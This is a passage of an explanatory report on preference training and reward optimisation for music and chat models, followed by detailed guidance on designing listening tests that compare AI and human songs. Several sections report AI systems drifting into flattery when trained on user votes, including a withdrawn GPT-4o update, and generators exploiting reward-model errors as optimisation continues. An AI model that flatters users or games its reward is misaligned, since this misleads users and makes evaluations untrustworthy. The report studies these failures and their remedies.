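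Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much additional votes help. Their gold model was much larger, with 70 billion parameters, and judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Arena. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score they could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many votes would raise it by only 40 per cent. They recommend that the distance a generator is allowed to move from the original grow only with the logarithm of the number of votes.

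The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well as its square root, though the square root fitted better for the larger ones. Aouad and colleagues added votes by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest 1,000. The improvement may therefore come as much from the wider range of prompts as from the extra votes. The peak still grew in much the same way when the researchers randomly changed about a third of the labels, but random errors differ from the bias caused by a shared taste for flattery or gloss.

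Both experiments used a model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human votes to future work. The closest evidence from music also relies on automatic measures. In *TuneJury*, a generator made 900 clips and was then trained on the 90 with the highest rewards. Stronger training raised the reward by up to 0.42 points, but a measure of distance from real recordings also rose, from 1.76 to 2.43. When the researchers repeated the process over several rounds at the gentlest setting, the reward fell.

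The result also depends on how good the generator is to begin with. Another *TuneJury* experiment kept the generators fixed and adjusted the random noise from which each clip begins. As rewards rose, the distance from real music fell from 4.26 to 2.05 for a generator with low initial rewards, but increased from 1.07 to 1.57 for one that had started with better rewards. A weak system has faults that almost any reasonable reward will penalise, so its output can improve more before the reward model's own mistakes start to make it worse.

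### Remedies and their evidence

Using expert raters is one possible remedy. For *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had music experts rank four candidate songs for each set of lyrics and instructions. They took the pair with the largest gap in preference from each group, about 2,000 pairs in all, and trained on them with DPO. All five automatic scores they report rose, with predicted enjoyment going from 7.63 to 7.71 out of 10. That is a good result for so few votes, since MusicRL used more than 300,000. But they did not train a second version on ordinary listeners' votes, so the raters' expertise may not have contributed to the gain. They also did not measure variety. The finished system did well in Artificial Analysis' blind arena, but as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, that result does not isolate the effect of the experts' votes.

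Where groups of raters disagree, a company could train a separate reward model for each, though none of the systems described here was built this way. Alibaba used three reward models, but they cover different qualities of a song rather than different groups of listeners. OpenAI concedes that with 500 million weekly users a single default personality "can't capture every preference", and it planned to offer several. Splitting the votes might do little harm. If peak gains are proportional to √(log M), dividing 300,000 votes equally between two groups would lower each group's peak by about 3 per cent. A small group could still have fewer votes than the minimum that Gao and colleagues found. Separate models also wouldn't reduce flattery, since training a model on the votes of people who enjoy it would lead to more of it.

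Combining several rewards can prevent damage caused by training on only one, but the output can still drift away from reference music. When Ziv and colleagues rewarded only the match between music and prompt, the match improved but the rhythm became less steady. Adding rewards for sound quality and musical consistency made the rhythm steadier than before training. They also required the chosen clip in each pair to beat the rejected one on all three scores. This rule improved sound and rhythm further, but the distance from reference music more than doubled, whereas it had stayed at its original level without the rule.

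Written criteria make it easier to see what a reward is for. *MuseCritic* (2026) compares two reward models for songs, one that writes a critique before scoring and one that scores directly. The researchers trained the same small generator with each, and the critiques brought small additional gains, only on automatic measures. *SymphonyGen* (2026), which generates orchestral music, used an acoustic measure as the reward instead of a vote, and training on it cut dissonance by nearly half. Listeners rated the results above the human-composed excerpts in every category except richness. The study did not isolate the reward's effect, but a criterion such as "less dissonance" can easily remove a quality that listeners value but the criterion leaves out.

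Fresh human tests after training provide the most direct evidence, as the piano model and *MR-FlowDPO* show. But the GPT-4o trial was also a fresh human test, and the model passed it. Such a test needs to measure something that the training did not reward. For a chatbot, testers could ask people weeks later whether the advice was good. For a picture generator, raters could view twenty pictures together and judge whether they would want more. OpenAI now promises to test for flattery and to hold back an update when testers object, even if user trials look good. It made these promises within days of the withdrawal, so they do not yet show that the measures work.

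### What the votes have improved

Preference training also produces ordinary gains, though its failures are easier to remember. In the experiments with a gold model, the gold model's score rises at first, and a company that stops training at that point keeps a real improvement. The piano generator and both of Ziv and colleagues' systems did better with human raters after preference training than before it. Until then, the piano model had only learned to imitate existing files, with no information about which results people would want to hear.

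Votes also capture qualities that researchers cannot easily describe or calculate. A listener can reject a song because the voice sounds lifeless without being able to say what makes it so. Feng and colleagues used expert rankings because existing automatic measures miss some differences that a listener hears at once.

OpenAI continued to value user feedback after April 2025. It still describes the thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users' reactions were also among the signals it was watching when it recognised the problem. Its plans included giving more weight to long-term satisfaction and letting more users try updates before release.

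## Designing a test that supports its claim

Researchers can prevent most errors in these tests before rating begins. In October 2026 Modrzejewski and colleagues published a nine-item protocol for listening tests of generated music. Audio engineers have followed stricter rules since 1994, though for a different task. Researchers testing whether people can tell AI songs from human ones can borrow from both, but they also need some rules that neither provides.

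### The protocol of 2026

| Item | What researchers should do or report | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompts and items | How they chose prompts and outputs, how many outputs they made per prompt, and a fixed random seed | Presenting the best outputs as typical |
| 2. Listeners | Number, recruitment, musical training, and whether any are authors; separate results for experts | Hiding a disagreement between groups in one average |
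| 3. Order | A new random order for each listener, with the systems' names hidden and their positions balanced | Penalising whatever people hear when they are tired |
| 4. Repeated measures | Several items per listener and several listeners per item | Blaming a system for one odd song or one harsh listener |
| 5. Intervals | An interval for the difference between systems | Reading too much into a noisy difference |
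| 6. Dependence | An analysis that allows for answers that share a listener or an item | Treating 1,000 related answers as 1,000 independent ones |
| 7. Multiple comparisons | A correction, or a statement that there was none | Reporting the one lucky result out of twenty |
| 8. Playback | Device, loudness, sample rate, length and cuts | Rewarding the louder file |
| 9. Independent validation | Human ratings of the same items that a learned judge scored | Treating a training target as evidence |

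The seed in item 1 is the number that fixes a generator's random choices, so publishing it helps others reproduce the sample. Researchers should choose it before they listen to anything, because otherwise someone could try fifty seeds and publish only the best result.

Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that an interval that includes zero does not show that two systems are equal (item 5). They add that low agreement among listeners does not by itself invalidate a comparison (item 6).

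Item 9 applies to reward models and other programs that predict human ratings. A program's scores are poor evidence about a generator that was trained to raise them. Human listeners have to rate the same songs as the program, because otherwise a gap between the two sets of ratings could come from the choice of songs. Scores can also mislead when the program played no part in the generator's training. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite evidence that programs trained on one well-known set of song ratings overrate pop.

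The protocol is mainly for comparing AI systems, so it has no rule for choosing human songs. It also does not specify which answers to offer, how to score "don't know", what to tell listeners about AI, or what to do when they recognise a song. It does not require an equivalence margin, a plan made in advance, or a check that listeners would have noticed a difference if there was one. It does not specify what to ask, either. Kader and Karmaker found that studies of generated music usually define their own rating criteria, so two studies could follow all nine items and still measure different things.

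### What audio engineers require

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications standards, sets out how to test audio systems for barely audible faults in *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), known as BS.1116. These systems include the codecs that compress music for streaming. A listener switches between three versions of a clip. Version A is labelled as the original. B and C are the processed version and a second copy of the original, called the hidden reference, but the listener isn't told which is which. The listener grades both against A. Someone who hears no fault will mark down the hidden reference about as often as the processed version, so researchers can use the grades to identify listeners who are guessing.

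ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), or BS.1534, covers larger faults with a method called MUSHRA. Listeners score up to twelve versions of a clip from 0 to 100. These include a hidden reference, which is an unlabelled copy of the original, and two anchors, which are copies without the sound above 3.5 or 7 kilohertz. The 3.5-kilohertz anchor sounds about as muffled as an old telephone line. Researchers exclude anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15 per cent of the clips, or the 7-kilohertz anchor above 90 on more than 15 per cent. If over a quarter of listeners score the 7-kilohertz anchor above 90 on a clip, the filtering probably changed that clip too little, and those scores don't count towards excluding anyone.

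Tests of AI art could adopt two of these rules directly. Under both standards, a finding of "no difference" is invalid unless the researchers show that the test was sensitive enough to detect one. ITU's BS.1116 suggests adding faults that experts, but not novices, are known to hear. If some listeners miss them, researchers have to replace those listeners and run the test again. BS.1116 also calls it "never justifiable" to exclude people because they disagree with the average, since this would create agreement that wasn't there.

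Other rules in these standards suit only codec tests. BS.1116 admits only expert listeners, and its results are not primarily meant to apply to the general public. Both standards also call for "critical" clips, the ones most likely to expose a fault, which makes sense when testing whether a codec ever fails audibly. In a test of a generator's typical songs, choosing such clips would mean cherry-picking its worst output.

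### Music without a correct version

A hidden reference works for codecs because a codec is supposed to return the sound it received. Lerch and colleagues explain that tests of sound quality in music usually need a reference, since distortion may be a fault or what the artist wanted. But a generator asked for a country song about divorce has no original to reproduce. If researchers used a human song as the reference, listeners would partly score how much the AI song resembled it.

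*Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar problem in synthetic speech, using 492 Hindi and Tamil listeners. In blind pairs, Tamil listeners slightly preferred the best synthesiser to a human recording, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to 3. In a standard MUSHRA test, where listeners also hear a human recording openly labelled as the reference, the same synthesiser scored 71 and the hidden human recording 85. When a different group took the test without the labelled reference, the synthesiser scored 77 and the human recording 79. Listeners who had the reference apparently marked the synthesiser down for differing from it.

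The anchor and the exclusion rule also caused problems. In Hindi, the anchor, a muffled copy of the human voice, outscored all three synthesisers, probably because it kept the speaker's intonation. Stricter rules for excluding listeners lowered the synthesisers' scores and raised the human recording's. Such rules exclude people who rate the reference low on the grounds that they are bad listeners, which is a mistake when a synthesiser can sound better than the reference.

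For sound systems without a suitable reference, ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019) has listeners judge against their own expectations. Researchers repeat some clips to check that each listener is consistent and, where possible, include a system of known quality. For music that a generator makes freely, Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend preference tests. A hidden reference can still help test the sound separately from the composing. Researchers could pass human recordings through the generator's own codec and ask whether listeners hear any damage.

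### A worked design: the songs

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that adults cannot tell a particular generator's country songs from country songs made by people.

The AI songs should represent what people get when they ask this version of the generator for country music. The researcher draws 60 requests from real users at random from a public collection and generates one song for each, with seeds chosen in advance. Every song stays in the test unless the file doesn't play. The researcher doesn't use songs posted online, which would be easier to collect, because their makers have already selected them.

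The researcher draws the 60 human songs at random from a list of professionally produced country songs released between 2018 and 2022. Suno appeared in 2023, so it is fairly safe to assume that humans wrote these songs. The recordings are also recent enough not to sound dated. Using this list limits the claim to professional country music.

Limiting the list to professional productions also keeps poor recording from revealing which songs are human. Both sets should have the same loudness, file format, bit rate, language and range of lengths. The researcher should not repair metallic voices in the AI songs, because the generator produces them and its users hear them too. The researcher also should not pick human songs because they sound like the AI ones, since that would make the test harder in the same way as Alexander's choice of pictures.

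### The raters and the controls

The raters are adults from one country, recruited to match its population in age, sex and education. Each hears ten whole songs of about three minutes and answers "AI" or "human" after each one. They learn beforehand that AI made about half of the songs. The session takes about half an hour, the longest that ITU's BS.1116 recommends without a break.

Eight of the ten songs come from the random samples, four of each kind. The last two are controls, one an obviously faulty song by an early generator and the other a human live recording with an audible audience. They serve the same purpose as ITU's anchors. If raters as a group get fewer than, say, 80 per cent of the controls right, the researcher cannot conclude anything from a score near chance on the other songs. The controls come last so that an obviously artificial song doesn't make the others seem human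 by comparison.

The researcher should not exclude anyone for missing a control song, although engineers would. The claim is about adults, some of whom are poor listeners, and removing them would raise the score, as the Beethoven filter in *Echoes of Humanity* probably did. The researcher excludes only people who skip part of the audio or ignore a spoken instruction, such as to press a certain key.

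Another 60 recruits, chosen at random, first train on 20 labelled excerpts, half by the generator and half by people, with none taken from songs in the test. If they then score above chance while the untrained raters do not, the songs differ in a way that most adults have not learned to notice. The claim about adults would still hold, but a headline calling the songs "indistinguishable" would be wrong.

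### How many songs and raters

The researcher decides in advance to count accuracy between 45 and 55 per cent as being unable to tell the difference. A rater who is right 55 per cent of the time makes nine mistakes in twenty songs, compared with an average of ten from guessing. The test needs a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming equivalence when raters are guessing. The table uses the variance formula from the Bach contests, with the same assumed spread between songs and between raters, and has each rater judge eight songs.

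| Songs in the test | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| 80 | about 3,500 |
| 100 | 556 |
| 120 | 357 |
| 160 | 246 |
| 200 | 208 |

With 77 songs or fewer, no number of raters would be enough. The design above uses 120 songs and 360 raters, so each song gets 24 answers. A small pilot should check the assumed spread of 15 points between songs. If the spread is 20 points, the test needs at least 138 songs.

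Varadhan and colleagues found that with fewer than 40 listeners and 40 sentences, adding listeners helped more than adding sentences. But all their synthesisers spoke the same sentences, so an awkward sentence affected every system. Human and AI songs share no such material, so the choice of songs affects the result more.

The total number of answers is a poor guide to precision. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example from 40 people and 40 items. Two hundred people judging the same eight AI songs would also produce 1,600 answers, but the choice of songs alone would give a standard error of at least 5.3 points.

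### The mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model estimates the average result together with the variation between raters and between songs. For rater i and song j, it is

Φ⁻¹(P("AI")) = β₀ + β₁x(j) + u(i) + v(i)x(j) + w(j)

In this model, x is ½ for an AI song and −½ for a human one, and Φ⁻¹ is the function z from the formula for d′. With this coding, β₁ is the d′ of a typical rater and −β₀ is the criterion c. Rater i's tendency to answer "AI" is u(i), and v(i) is how far that rater's sensitivity is above or below average. How artificial song j sounds compared with others of its kind is w(j). The model treats u, v and w as random draws from bell curves, so its conclusions can extend to similar people and songs outside the test.

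*Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that older methods such as analysis of variance can treat only one factor as random, usually the people. A common workaround is to run one analysis by person and another by item, but *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain-scanning experiments, warns that this does not keep false positives at their stated rate.

To test the claim, the researcher converts the model's estimates into average accuracy across raters and songs, with a 90 per cent interval. If the whole interval lies between 45 and 55 per cent, the data support the claim. The researcher should also report how much accuracy varies between songs. If raters recognised half the AI songs every time and took the other half for human every time, their accuracy on AI songs would be 50 per cent, but it would be wrong to conclude that they couldn't tell the difference.

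### Fixing the plan in advance

A preregistration is a dated public plan that researchers file before collecting data. For this test, it would contain the lists of songs and requests, the seeds, the numbers of songs and raters, the questions, the exclusions, the margin and the model. The researchers would also state in it how they will interpret each possible result. An interval from 49 to 57 per cent, for example, would count as inconclusive. Without that commitment, a company could call the same interval proof that people can't tell the difference, and a critic could claim that listeners had nearly shown they can.

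The ITU's BS.1534 strongly advises researchers to specify the statistical model while they design the experiment. It also lets them stop recruiting once a result is significant, which is a mistake unless the analysis corrects for it. When there is no real difference, someone who checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will still find one about 14 per cent of the time. The plan should fix the number of raters or include a correction for early checks.

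### What the test costs

The 360 untrained raters would listen for a total of 180 hours. *Echoes of Humanity* paid each crowd worker £2 for a task of about 15 minutes. At that rate, the untrained raters would cost £1,440, not counting fees, the trained group or replacements for excluded raters.

Permission to use the human songs may be harder to get than funding. Owners of famous songs may refuse more often than others, so refusals can distort a random sample. The researcher should draw replacements at random and report how many owners refused. Songs under free licences avoid this problem, but they represent a different population.

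Raters will also know some of the human songs. After each song, the researcher asks raters whether they have heard it before. If they say yes, the researcher drops their answer for that song and keeps their others. The AI songs are new, so the number of times raters claim to know one shows how often they mistakenly think they recognise a song. Since such mistakes may be more common for songs that sound human, the researcher should also report the result with all answers included.

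A generator may be obsolete before the paper testing it appears. *Echoes of Humanity* ran its test in June and July 2025, when its oldest AI songs may already have been almost two years old. Naming the version in the title keeps the claim accurate even after the version is outdated. For a repeat test, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends new items chosen by the same criteria, and often more of them. What listeners rate as "excellent" also shifts as they hear newer systems, especially for synthetic speech, according to *MUSHRA-1S* (2025). To measure progress between two versions, researchers should therefore have the same raters judge songs from both.

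### Which shortcuts do least harm

Halving the number of raters weakens the test less than halving the number of songs. With 180 raters and 120 songs, the narrowest margin the test could reliably confirm would widen from 5 to 5.8 points, and listening costs would halve. With 360 raters and 60 songs, the margin would widen to 6.4 points with no saving in listening costs.

Testing people at home reduces accuracy only slightly and may even suit the claim, since most adults don't listen to music in a laboratory. Cheap speakers can hide faults, so the researcher should ask what equipment people used. Dropping the trained group is also acceptable if the controls stay. The test could then still support a claim about untrained adults, but it would provide weaker evidence about whether the songs differ.

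One-minute excerpts would cut listening time by two thirds, but listeners couldn't judge long-range form from them, so the title should include "one-minute excerpts". Hand-picking the songs or choosing the margin after seeing the results would save almost no effort, and either could determine the outcome.
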